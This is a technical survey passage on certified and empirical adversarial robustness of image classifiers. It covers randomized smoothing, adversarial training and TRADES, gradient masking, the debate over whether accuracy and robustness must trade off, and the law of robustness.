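In 2019, certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Predicting without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds on ImageNet with 100 copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of the images. An attacker can make it abstain more often. According to the certificate, no change within the radius will alter the true majority, but a change just inside the radius can bring the vote so close to a tie that a finite sample cannot identify the winning class.

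### Why more noise blurs the classes

Doubling s would double the certified radius if the vote shares stayed the same, but they change with s. Suppose a network classifies points on a line and is always right, and the correct answer is "cat" between −0.5 and 0.5 and "dog" everywhere else. At the centre of the cat region, noise with s = 0.25 gives "cat" 95% of the votes and a radius of 0.42. With s = 0.5, the share is 68% and the radius is 0.24. With s = 1, the share is 38%, so "dog" wins even at the centre and the smoothed classifier never answers "cat". The noise therefore has to be small compared with the regions the classes occupy.

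In photographs, noise also hides the details that distinguish one class from another. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) measured the effect on CIFAR-10, using a diffusion model to remove most of the noise before a pretrained classifier labels the image. The columns after the noise level give certified accuracy at each radius.

| Noise level s | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
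| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |

The zeros come from the cap on the radius. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger photographs tolerate more noise because their content is spread over more pixels. On ImageNet, a comparable system with s = 0.5 still had 74.4% accuracy at radius 0.

The theorem holds for any network, but the vote is rarely useful when the network was trained without noise. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, smoothed a CIFAR-10 network trained this way. At s = 0.5 the vote was right for 8.4% of the images, slightly worse than guessing. Training the network on noisy images raised this to 63.4%. Randomized smoothing works without a limit on the layers, but the network must be able to classify very noisy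 images.

### Randomized smoothing in 2026

Smoothing's best results rely on diffusion models. These models estimate the noise imperfectly, so the classifier receives slightly distorted images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports higher certified accuracy after training the classifier to withstand these distortions.

Sun and colleagues choose the noise level separately for each image. The proof requires nearby images to get the same level, so they certify the choice of level with a separate vote, then use the smaller of its radius and the classification's radius. On ImageNet, the system certifies 48.0% of images at radius 1 and 17.0% at radius 2. A fixed level of 0.5 certifies 52.4% at radius 1 but none at radius 2. The extra vote raised the time per image on CIFAR-10 from 14 to 23 seconds.

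Lin and colleagues cut the time per image on CIFAR-10 from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds by estimating the vote instead of counting actual votes. They treat most of the network as linear near the image and calculate how noise would spread through it. They report 85.4% certified accuracy at radius 0 for the same kind of network whose real vote was right only 8.4% of the time. The theorem needs a lower bound on the real vote share, and an estimate this far from the real vote does not provide one, so these figures should not count as certificates for the smoothed classifier.

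Discarding some of the votes can also break the guarantee. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) studies systems that discard noisy copies on which the network is unsure. In its example, the input is a single number and s = 1. The network answers "A" for copies below −1 and "B" for copies above 1, and the system discards the copies in between. At x = −0.1, 18.4% of all copies vote for A and 13.6% for B, so A gets 57.6% of the remaining votes. The usual formula then certifies a radius of 0.19, although the prediction changes at x = 0, which is 0.1 away.

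Keeping the discarded copies in the total fixes the problem. With shares of 0.184 and 0.136, the formula gives ½ × (−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.1, which is exactly right. Khilji and colleagues also found real label changes inside the supposedly safe radii of a published filter.

### Training for smoothness without a proof

The cheapest approach is to encourage smoothness during training and then test the result with attacks. A gradient penalty adds the slope of the scores at the training inputs to the loss. Hein and Andriushchenko's version averages

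‖∇Fᵢ(x) − ∇Fⱼ(x)‖²

over all training inputs x and all pairs of classes i and j. They report that it made classifiers more robust with little or no loss of accuracy. The penalty itself certifies nothing, and their guarantees come from the separate local bound.

Adversarial training looks beyond the training input itself. It chooses the network's weights to minimise the average of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(F(x + δ), y),

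where y is the correct class. At each training step, an attack searches for the change δ that raises the loss most, usually by taking several small steps along the gradient and returning to the permitted distance whenever it leaves it. The network then trains on the altered image. If the search always found the worst change, a low loss would show that the training images are robust. As Brau and colleagues point out, it finds only an approximation, so training minimises a loss that is lower than the true worst case.

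TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, separates accuracy from smoothness:

loss(F(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(F(x), F(x + δ)).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the predicted probabilities differ between the two images. Only the first term depends on the correct class. The second penalizes the network for giving different predictions on nearby images, whether or not those predictions are correct, and β sets its weight. The two-term GloRo loss has much the same structure, but it uses a proven bound where TRADES uses the worst change an attack can find.

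These methods make networks smoother near the data, as measurements of local Lipschitz constants confirm, and they don't restrict the architecture. In Chiron and colleagues' comparison, the adversarially trained network was more accurate than the constrained network with a Lipschitz constant of 4, both on clean images and under attack, but it came with no guarantee.

### When a small gradient hides the boundary

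A small slope at an input does not limit the slope a short distance away. At x = 0.1, tanh(100x) has a slope of about 0.0000008. Extending the score from there in a straight line would put the boundary more than a million units away, but it is only 0.1 away, at x = 0. If the training inputs were −0.1 and 0.1, a gradient penalty computed at those inputs would be almost zero.

The classifier tanh(100x) would also defeat a simple attack. Most attacks follow the gradient, but at x = 0.1 a computer using the usual 32-bit numbers rounds tanh(10) to exactly 1 and can return a gradient of zero. The attack then has no direction to follow and fails, so the classifier looks robust. Removing the tanh doesn't change the classification, because tanh(100x) has the same sign as 100x. An attacker who removes it gets a slope of 100 everywhere and reaches the boundary immediately.

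Something similar happened with *defensive distillation*, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015. They divided the scores by a large number before softmax during training and left out the division afterwards. This made the finished network's scores so large that softmax returned probabilities of almost exactly 0 or 1, with gradients close to zero, and existing attacks mostly failed. In 2016 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner attacked the scores instead of the probabilities and succeeded about as often as on an unprotected network, because multiplying the scores by a constant had not moved the decision boundaries.

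Other defences hid the gradient by adding steps that have no useful slope, such as rounding the pixel values, or by changing the image at random before classifying it. Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recently published defences in 2018 and found that seven depended on hiding the gradient. They broke six of these completely and one partly. They got around steps with no useful slope by using a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and around random changes by averaging the gradient over many draws.

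Adversarial training can also hide gradients if the training attack is weak. When the attack takes only one step, the network can lower its loss by bending the scores near each training image so that the step goes in the wrong direction. Attacks with several steps make this harder, and Athalye and colleagues found no hidden gradients in the adversarial training method Aleksander Madry and colleagues published in 2017.

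Another method can still certify the predictions of an adversarially trained network. The detector that refused 93.6% of clean images on an ordinary network refused only 32.2% after adversarial training, because the clean images had larger margins. Salman and colleagues applied adversarial training to the smoothed classifier, attacking the vote instead of the network alone, and certified more images on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than earlier methods.

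## Do the data force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness?

Adversarial training puts no Lipschitz limit on a network's layers, yet it lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6 points in the comparison by Chiron and colleagues. Such a limit therefore cannot be the only reason robust classifiers lose accuracy. Some researchers attribute the loss to the data, arguing that if an accurate classifier has to rely on features that a small perturbation can reverse, no training method can deliver both accuracy and robustness. Others have measured the distances between classes in common image datasets and concluded that the data allow both.

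### One reliable feature and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used an artificial data set to argue that the trade-off is forced. Each input has the label +1 or −1, with equal probability. The first number in the input equals the label with probability p and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the other d numbers comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, whose mean is η for one label and −η for the other.

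Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change every number by up to 0.06, an L∞ radius of 2η, can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03. The average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The same attack can move the first number only from 1 to 0.94, so that feature stays reliable.

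Tsipras and colleagues prove that at this radius, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δ · p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

The 19% comes from the inputs whose first number is misleading. These inputs make up 5% of the data, and a classifier that errs on 1% of all inputs must get at least four fifths of them right by following the weak features. If an attack changes the weak features of an input with the label +1 and a correct first number, that input becomes indistinguishable from one with the label −1 and a misleading first number, so the classifier outputs −1 at least four fifths of the time. It therefore withstands the attack on at most a fifth of the 95% of inputs with a correct first number, which is 19% of all inputs.

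A classifier that uses only the first number scores 95% on both accuracy and robustness. More data cannot remove the trade-off, because the theorem covers every classifier, including the most accurate one possible.

The conflict depends on measuring distance in L∞. Changing 10,000 numbers by 0.06 each is an L2 change of 6, while flipping the first number takes an L2 change of 2, so in L2 the weak features together are more robust than the first number. Their sum divided by 100 is a 1-Lipschitz score with a mean of 3 or −3, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 1. At an L2 radius of 0.5, this score correctly classifies and certifies 99.4% of inputs.

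Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real data by training linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to weakly informative pixels, while adversarial training ignored them. Ordinary training on only the more informative pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. This is evidence that ordinary training uses fragile features, but it doesn't show that every accurate classifier must use them. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that networks may rely on such features even where a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists.

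### A lower bound set by the loss

Krishnan, Al Makdah and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing*, start from the Lipschitz constant instead of an attack. Among all functions with a constant of at most α, they look for the one with the lowest average loss. They also solve the reverse problem of finding the smallest constant that keeps the average loss below a chosen level. For a given level, this minimum depends only on the loss function and the data distribution, so no network can meet that level with a smaller constant. Lowering the permitted loss raises the minimum, except where a constant function already meets the target. They conclude that robustness beyond this bound must reduce performance.

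The bound applies to the loss but not to accuracy, because rescaling the scores can change the loss without changing the predicted labels. Suppose a cat image and a dog image are 0.5 apart, with target scores of 1 and −1 and the squared error as the loss. For any constant L up to 4, the best scores are L/4 and −L/4, so the loss per image is (1 − L/4)². The loss is zero with L = 4 and 0.81 with L = 0.4, but both classifiers label the two images correctly and certify a radius of 0.25 around each.

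Krishnan and colleagues give an example with the same pattern, in which a classifier predicts the colour of the checkerboard square that a point lies in. As they permitted a higher loss, the smallest possible Lipschitz constant fell and the classifier's confidence gradually dropped towards 50%. Accuracy stayed at 93% until the permitted increase in loss reached 0.25, at which point accuracy fell to 54%.

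On MNIST, accuracy fell as the limit on the Lipschitz constant tightened. This can happen even when the data don't force a trade-off, for the same reason that a low temperature reduces accuracy.

### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the data allow both accuracy and robustness. They first measured the L∞ distance from every training and test image in four datasets to the nearest training image with a different label. One of the datasets, Restricted ImageNet, is a nine-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives the smallest distances for each dataset. Its last column is half the smallest distance between training images with different labels. By the midpoint argument, this is the largest radius at which a classifier can be robust on all the training images.

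| Images | Usual attack radius | Training to training | Test to training | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

Yang and colleagues say the classes are separated by 3 to 7 times the usual attack radius, although their figures for Restricted ImageNet give 36 times. The last column is the fairer comparison. For SVHN, the largest possible radius is about 1.5 times the usual one, the smallest ratio of any dataset here. When Yang and colleagues assigned the labels at random, the classes came closer together, so the separation is not just a result of all images being far apart.

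The L2 distances between classes leave even more room for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. According to Huster and colleagues' measurements, at most 5% of CIFAR-10 images could be too close to another class to be certified at a radius of 36/255. LipNeXt, trained without generated images, either misclassifies or fails to certify 26.8% of the test images at that radius.

### From separation to a robust classifier

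Yang and colleagues then prove that separation is enough for a perfectly accurate and robust classifier to exist. Suppose that inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart. Give class i the score

Fᵢ(x) = −(distance from x to the nearest input of class i) / r.

For an input that belongs to class y, the score of y is 0 and every other score is at most −2. Moving the input by less than r changes each distance by less than r, and so each score by less than 1. The score of y therefore stays above −1 and all the others stay below −1, so the prediction remains correct.

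Their theorem states that these scores are locally Lipschitz, within a distance r of the data. But the proof bounds the change in each distance using the triangle inequality, which holds for any two points, so the proof also shows that each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r over the whole input space. With two classes, half the difference between the scores equals von Luxburg and Bousquet's function with D = 2r.

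Nobody can compute these scores for photographs, because that would require every image each class could contain. With only the training images, the function becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which can be robust but inaccurate. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes the problem as misalignment, meaning that an image can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to any other image of its own class.

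Yang and colleagues trained networks on data that included the test images, to check that ordinary network designs can represent a classifier that is both robust and accurate. On CIFAR-10, the networks reached 100% accuracy on clean images and 99.99% under attack. On MNIST and SVHN, both accuracies were at least 99.9%. Because the networks were trained on the test images, these results don't measure how well they would classify new images, but they make it unlikely that the network designs are the obstacle.

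### Accuracy and robustness in trained networks

If a suitable classifier exists, training must be failing to find it. Yang and colleagues compared several training methods, attacking each network within the usual radius. They estimated the local Lipschitz constant by searching near each test image for the change that moved the outputs most relative to its size, then averaging the results. This estimate is a lower bound. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10.

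| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under attack, test images | Under attack, training images | Local constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 426 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 29 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 93.5% | 26 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 85.0% | 43.7% | 88.3% | 28 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 91.2% | 13 |

The strongest TRADES setting reduced the local Lipschitz constant by a factor of about 33 and clean accuracy by 9.3 percentage points. But a small constant was not enough for robustness. The gradient penalty gave nearly the same constant as adversarial training but half the accuracy under attack. As with certificates, the constant has to be compared with the margin.

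Yang and colleagues attribute the trade-off to poor generalization. The adversarially trained network was both accurate and robust on its 50,000 training images, but much less so on the test images. Its accuracy fell from 99.8% on the training set to 83.5% on the test set without an attack, and from 93.5% to 43.5% under attack.

The loss of clean accuracy was smaller on other images. With the larger of two MNIST networks, the strongest TRADES setting had about the same clean accuracy as ordinary training (99.6% against 99.5%) and raised accuracy under attack from 86.0% to 98.7%. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES with β = 1 lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points and raised accuracy under attack from 7.9% to 79.9%.

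To improve generalization, they added dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training.

| Images and method | Dropout | Clean accuracy | Under attack, test images | Under attack, training images | Local constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, TRADES, β = 3 | No | 91.9% | 54.4% | 87.7% | 10.2 |
| SVHN, TRADES, β = 3 | Yes | 94.1% | 62.4% | 70.3% | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, β = 6 | No | 84.5% | 48.6% | 91.2% | 13.1 |
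| CIFAR-10, TRADES, β = 6 | Yes | 84.7% | 52.3% | 78.8% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | No | 83.5% | 43.5% | 93.5% | 26.2 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Yes | 85.2% | 43.1% | 87.1% | 31.6 |

Dropout narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy in all three cases, but mostly by lowering accuracy on the attacked training images. For TRADES on CIFAR-10, the gap shrank by 16.2 points, of which only 3.7 came from higher accuracy on test images. With adversarial training, dropout made the network steeper and slightly less robust. The most accurate robust network on CIFAR-10 reached 86.4% on clean images, 7.4 points below the ordinary network with dropout. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or less are weak evidence.

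Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021) prove in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* that, even when the classes are separated, a robust linear classifier can need more examples than an accurate one by a factor proportional to the number of dimensions, unless the separation is well above what the robustness radius requires.

### What a finite sample can show

Yang and colleagues object that the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues are not separated, while real images are. The two artificial classes overlap because normal distributions are unbounded. But a sample of those data would easily pass the separation test. If we draw 50,000 inputs from the example with d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, then almost certainly every pair with different labels will differ by more than 4 in at least one of the 10,000 independent noisy features. That separation is more than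 60 times the attack radius of 0.06, compared with about 7 times for CIFAR-10.

New test inputs would be just as far from the training inputs. By the separation theorem, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust on the whole sample. But on the distribution, any classifier with 99% accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. In high dimensions, classes can overlap even when a sample of this size contains no close pairs.

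Yang and colleagues also point out that the trade-off requires a radius of at least 2η, and they argue that the usual radii are much smaller than the separation between images. But η measures how strongly one weak feature indicates the label, not how far apart the inputs are. In the sample above, a radius of 0.06 is far smaller than the separation but large enough to reverse every weak feature.

The researchers acknowledge that their measurements do not imply that perfect accuracy and robustness are possible on the underlying distribution. They argue that close images of different classes, if they exist, are too rare to appear in the test sets. This rules out such pairs as the cause of the trade-off on these benchmarks, but the features that carry over to new images may still be fragile.

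### Duplicates and wrong labels

The separation figures leave out a few bad images. One SVHN image appears twice, once labelled 1 and once labelled 5, and another is plainly mislabelled. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 training images, which raised the smallest distance between images with different labels from 0 to 0.094. In Restricted ImageNet, three images appear under both the cat and dog labels.

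Duplicate images with conflicting labels are also rare in other datasets. *OCCAM* (2024) reports 8 among 40,000 images from ImageNet, 4 among 40,000 from Tiny ImageNet, 3 among 20,000 from CIFAR-100 and none in CIFAR-10. A single such pair reduces the smallest distance between classes to zero, but one can count the bad images as errors and apply the distance function to the rest. At the rate found in ImageNet, this lowers accuracy by about 0.02 percentage points.

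### Ambiguous photographs

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, reject the argument from separation because taking a photograph loses information. A dog photographed from behind, for example, may look like a cat. The *Bayes error* is the share of inputs that even the best possible classifier gets wrong because their class is uncertain. As evidence of this uncertainty, they cite a project in which people relabelled CIFAR-10 images and disagreed on the label for more than a third of them.

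Zhang and Sun estimate that no classifier can exceed 67.49% certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ radius of 2/255. This limit falls as the radius grows. The best certified training method they list had reached 62.84% by 2023.

The ceiling is probably much too low. Brau and colleagues report 74% accuracy under attack at 8/255, four times that radius. Attacks can miss adversarial examples, so this result does not disprove the ceiling, but it makes the ceiling hard to believe. Ambiguous images alone cannot explain as many errors as the ceiling implies, since the Vision Transformer classifies 99.5% of the clean test images correctly. Most of the loss would have to come from clear images that lie within the radius of an ambiguous image or another class.

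One reason the ceiling could be too low is the way Zhang and Sun estimate each class's distribution. They place a smooth bump of probability around every known image, and in 3,072 dimensions the overlap between classes depends heavily on how wide the bumps are.

Their formula also counts the perturbation twice. It spreads each input evenly over its neighbourhood and then requires robustness for the spread-out inputs. Suppose cats lie evenly between −1.1 and −0.1 on a line, and dogs between 0.1 and 1.1. A boundary at 0 classifies all of them correctly, even after any change smaller than 0.1. But the formula gives a ceiling of about 97.5% for a radius just below 0.1.

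### Radii that erase the class

Accuracy and robustness must conflict at a large enough radius. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an L∞ change of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier assigns that grey image only one label, so at this radius it can be both robust and correct for only one class. On CIFAR-10, that limits robust accuracy to 10%. The usual radius of 0.031 is far below 0.5.

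### Classes that meet without a gap

Two mathematical papers from late 2026 consider distributions in which the classes touch. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) shows that there is then a trade-off between accuracy and robustness even when the distribution is known exactly, because inputs near the decision boundary are always open to attack. Simplifying the boundary puts fewer inputs at risk but can reduce clean accuracy.

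For example, suppose the inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1, and all are dogs except for a stretch of cats 0.03 long. The attack radius is 0.01. The most accurate classifier gets every input right, but the 4% of inputs within 0.01 of either end of the stretch, on both sides, are vulnerable, so its robust accuracy is 96%. A classifier that always answers "dog" has a clean accuracy of only 97%, but its robust accuracy is also 97%.

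Zhang and colleagues calculate the worst trade-off of this kind over a family of distributions. When the allowed loss of clean accuracy is very small, raising it slightly does not increase robustness. Over a middle range, allowing a larger loss increases robustness, but beyond that range it brings no further gain.

The conflict can be mild. In one of their examples, with n training inputs and an attack radius of 1/√n, the excess error under attack shrinks in proportion to n^(−3/8) for the best robust method. For methods that also keep the best possible rate for clean error, it shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/3). Ignoring constant factors, the second error is larger by a factor of n^(1/24), which is about 1.8 for a million inputs.

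The trade-off can persist even with unlimited data. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that it does for mixtures of normal distributions, whose classes always overlap.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, bound the distance between the best robust boundary and the most accurate one. They allow any classifier and assume that the two classes' probabilities move apart steadily on either side of the accurate boundary. For an attack radius ε, the distance is at most a constant times ε if the accurate boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners. The robust boundary therefore approaches the accurate one as the radius shrinks.

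For smooth boundaries, the constant in Morris and colleagues' bound grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 dimensions, so the bound may be too large to be useful at the usual radii. The result is also compatible with Tsipras and colleagues' theorem, which does not apply when the radius is below 2η.

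## Does smoothness need larger models or more examples?

If a classifier can be both accurate and robust on common image datasets, trained networks must fall short for some other reason. They may have too few parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to be smooth, or they may be trained on too few images to learn which smooth function is correct. A theorem from 2021 suggests the problem is too few parameters, but most of the evidence from CIFAR-10 suggests it is too few images.

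### The law of robustness

A model with about n parameters can usually fit n labels, just as n unknowns are usually enough to solve n equations. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proved that fitting noisy labels with a smooth function takes about d times as many parameters, where d is the number of input dimensions.

Suppose a model has p parameters and the labels contain random noise with variance σ². If the model's mean squared error on the n training examples is σ² − ε or less, it fits the labels more closely than the noise should allow. With high probability, its Lipschitz constant is then at least about

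(ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

up to a constant factor and logarithms. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The labels are noisy, so no function of the input predicts them perfectly.
- The parameters have a limited size, and a small change in them changes the outputs only a little. Otherwise a single parameter with enough digits could encode every function one might need.
- The inputs satisfy *isoperimetry*, which means that a smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all of them. Precisely, a function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its average by t or more with probability at most 2 · exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant. Normal distributions and uniform distributions on spheres have this property when the inputs have a typical length of 1. The theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.

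The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are random, either +1 or −1, and the function must match them exactly. The average of any single function with values between −1 and 1 is at least 1 away from one of the two labels, so by isoperimetry the function equals that label on at most a fraction of about exp(−d/L²) of the inputs. About half the training examples have that label, so the chance of matching them all is at most about exp(−nd/L²). With N functions to choose from, the chance that at least one fits is at most N times as large. Rounding the parameters of a model with p parameters leaves roughly e^p possible functions, ignoring logarithms. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless p is at least about nd/L², or equivalently, L is at least about √(nd/p).

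For random inputs on a sphere, about nd parameters are also enough. The inputs are almost certainly at least 1 apart, so one can put a smooth bump on each, whose height equals the input's label. Storing the positions and heights takes n(d + 1) numbers.

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images, each with d = 3,072 dimensions, so nd is about 154 million. For a network with p = 1.5 million parameters, the smallest size in Prach and colleagues' comparison of seven designs, √(nd/p) is about 10. √(nd/p) falls to 1 at 154 million parameters.

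These numbers show how the constant scales and are not limits for real networks. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives a version of the theorem with explicit constants, where a factor of 1/512 in front of the square root reduces the 10 to less than 0.02. The units also matter, because the values in a CIFAR-10 image vary by about 0.25 around their averages, which makes an image's typical distance from the average image about 14 rather than 1. A slope of 10 therefore becomes about 0.7 on the usual pixel scale. Scores of +1 and −1 with that slope would still allow a certified radius of about 1.4, ten times the common test radius.

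### Fitting noise is not the same as classifying well

The law applies only to models that fit the noise in their training labels. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level can avoid its conclusion, and that experiments with adversarial training had already found this helpful. Without noise, the family could contain a smooth function that fits every label, so there would be no lower bound to prove.

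The law also applies to squared error against fixed labels, so the scale of the scores matters. Béthune and colleagues' network memorised random labels with a Lipschitz constant of only 1.002. This does not contradict the law, because scores that barely favour the right class count as correct predictions even though their squared error is large.

*The Price of Robustness* removes the dependence on scale by replacing the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. If a classifier fits noisy labels too closely, this distance is at most about √(p/(nd)), so a large distance again requires about nd parameters. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the average distance grew with the width of the network and then levelled off. But the fully connected networks classified only about half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so the results are weak evidence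 about accurate classifiers.

A large network is not automatically smooth. Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues that random-feature models, in which the first layer stays random and only the last is trained, remain fragile at any size.

A smooth fit to the training data also doesn't guarantee robustness on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026) show why in *Does Order Matter*. Suppose the noise variance is 0.25 and a function with Lipschitz constant 1 has a training error of 0.09. An attack of size 0.1 can raise its training error to at most (0.3 + 0.1)² = 0.16. On new data, the error is at least 0.25 even without an attack, so the gap between training and test error under attack is at least 0.09. With the same training error, a smaller Lipschitz constant would increase this guaranteed gap, because it lowers the limit on training error under attack but not the minimum error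 on new data.

### Predictions for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with published experiments on adversarial training, but stressed that the comparison was highly speculative. On MNIST, accuracy under attack had jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters, and reached 95% at about 3 million. With all 784 pixels as dimensions, nd is 47 million. But images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so Bubeck and Sellke used an effective dimension of between 15 and 150. The law then requires roughly 1 to 10 million parameters, which is much closer to the experiments than the 60,000 needed for an ordinary fit.

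For ImageNet, they predicted that good robust models would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, when the largest robustly trained networks had at most a billion. This assumes training on all 14 million images and an effective dimension of roughly 700 to 7,000. Most researchers train on a subset of 1.3 million images, for which the same calculation gives about 1 to 9 billion parameters. LipNeXt is in that range, with 2 billion parameters, but certifies fewer than half of the test images. They also cite an estimate that ImageNet's effective dimension is about 40, which would lower the requirement for the subset to about 50 million parameters. The effective dimension is too uncertain for this calculation to be a useful guide to how large a network should be.

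### Extensions and tests since 2021

The factor d in the law comes from assuming isoperimetry. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), Wu, Huang and Zhang dropped that assumption and obtained two weaker bounds for inputs in a bounded region. One is about √(n/p), which is 0.18 in the CIFAR-10 example. The other, n^(1/d), does not depend on the number of parameters, but with 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions it is only 1.004, ignoring constant factors.

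Peter keeps the factor d under a weaker assumption that allows large deviations from the average to be more common. The original rate then holds only if the model's complexity is at most 61 times the number of examples, which is about 3 million for CIFAR-10. Complexity is at least several times the number of parameters p, so even the network with 1.5 million parameters exceeds this limit. Above the limit, the proven bound becomes weaker, and for some distributions no proof could avoid that.

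Trained networks can be less smooth than the law allows. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) reports a numerical test in which the predicted minimum Lipschitz constant fell as the networks grew, but the measured constant stayed near 5. Training may not have reached the smoothest possible fit. In ordinary networks, however, Khromov and Singh found that beyond a certain width, wider networks became smoother, in line with the law.

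### Parameters spent on the certificate

Even a network with a robust decision boundary may need extra parameters before its robustness can be certified. Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, traces this to activation functions such as ReLU and MaxMin, which build a score function out of flat pieces. The inputs with a certified radius of exactly ε therefore also form a surface made of flat pieces, whereas the surface of inputs at a true distance of ε from the boundary is curved wherever the boundary has a corner.

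The score max(x₁, x₂) is negative only if both coordinates are negative. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, and its decision boundary has a right-angled corner at the origin. At the point (0.8, 0.8), the score is 0.8, which gives a certified radius of 0.8. The nearest boundary point is the origin, 1.13 away, so the point is robust at a radius of 1, but the score cannot certify this.

The problem gets worse as the number of dimensions grows. For the maximum of d inputs, no point inside the cube where every coordinate is between 0 and ε has a certificate for radius ε. Only the points within ε of the origin are actually vulnerable, and they fill 79% of the cube in two dimensions but 0.25% in ten.

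A network can fix this by approximating the curve with many small flat pieces. Leino generated two classes of points around a right-angled corner, all far enough from the boundary to be robust. Two hidden neurons were enough to draw the boundary, but certifying nearly all the points took 200. A network that is too small may instead learn a blunter corner, which lowers its accuracy. Extra neurons also have a drawback. Training rounds off the corners only near training images, so a new image near another corner may go uncertified. Leino therefore suggests developing smooth activation functions.

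The effect on image classifiers is unclear. The share of predictions that are correct and robust but uncertified is at most the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. In the networks of Araujo and colleagues, this gap was small at a radius of 36/255 but much larger at a radius of 1, where the shape of the corners could matter more. The gap does not include any accuracy lost because training produced a blunter boundary.

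### Easy to learn, but not robustly

Prach and Lampert argue that the main obstacle is a lack of data. They prove that for any number of training examples, there are problems for which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but no method can learn a robust one from that many examples.

The construction gives each input a list of large features, each +1 or −1, plus one tiny feature. A rule chosen at random assigns a label to every combination of the large features. The sign of the tiny feature always matches the label, so a classifier that uses that sign is always right. If an attacker sets the tiny feature to zero, the classifier has to apply the rule to the large features instead.

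For n = 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 22 large features, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them. A learner has only a 50% chance of guessing the label of any other combination, so average robust accuracy is below 51%. Someone who knew the whole rule could classify every input correctly and robustly.

The random rule makes this an extreme case, since real images have patterns that carry over from one image to another. Earlier work found a smaller gap. According to Prach and Lampert, Schmidt and colleagues described a problem in 2018 in which one example is enough for an accurate classifier, but the number needed for L∞ robustness grows roughly with the square root of the dimension.

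### Doubling the training set

To test the effect of training set size on real images, Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. They made proportionally more passes through smaller subsets to keep the total computation constant. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 percentage points of certified robust accuracy at a radius of 36/255.

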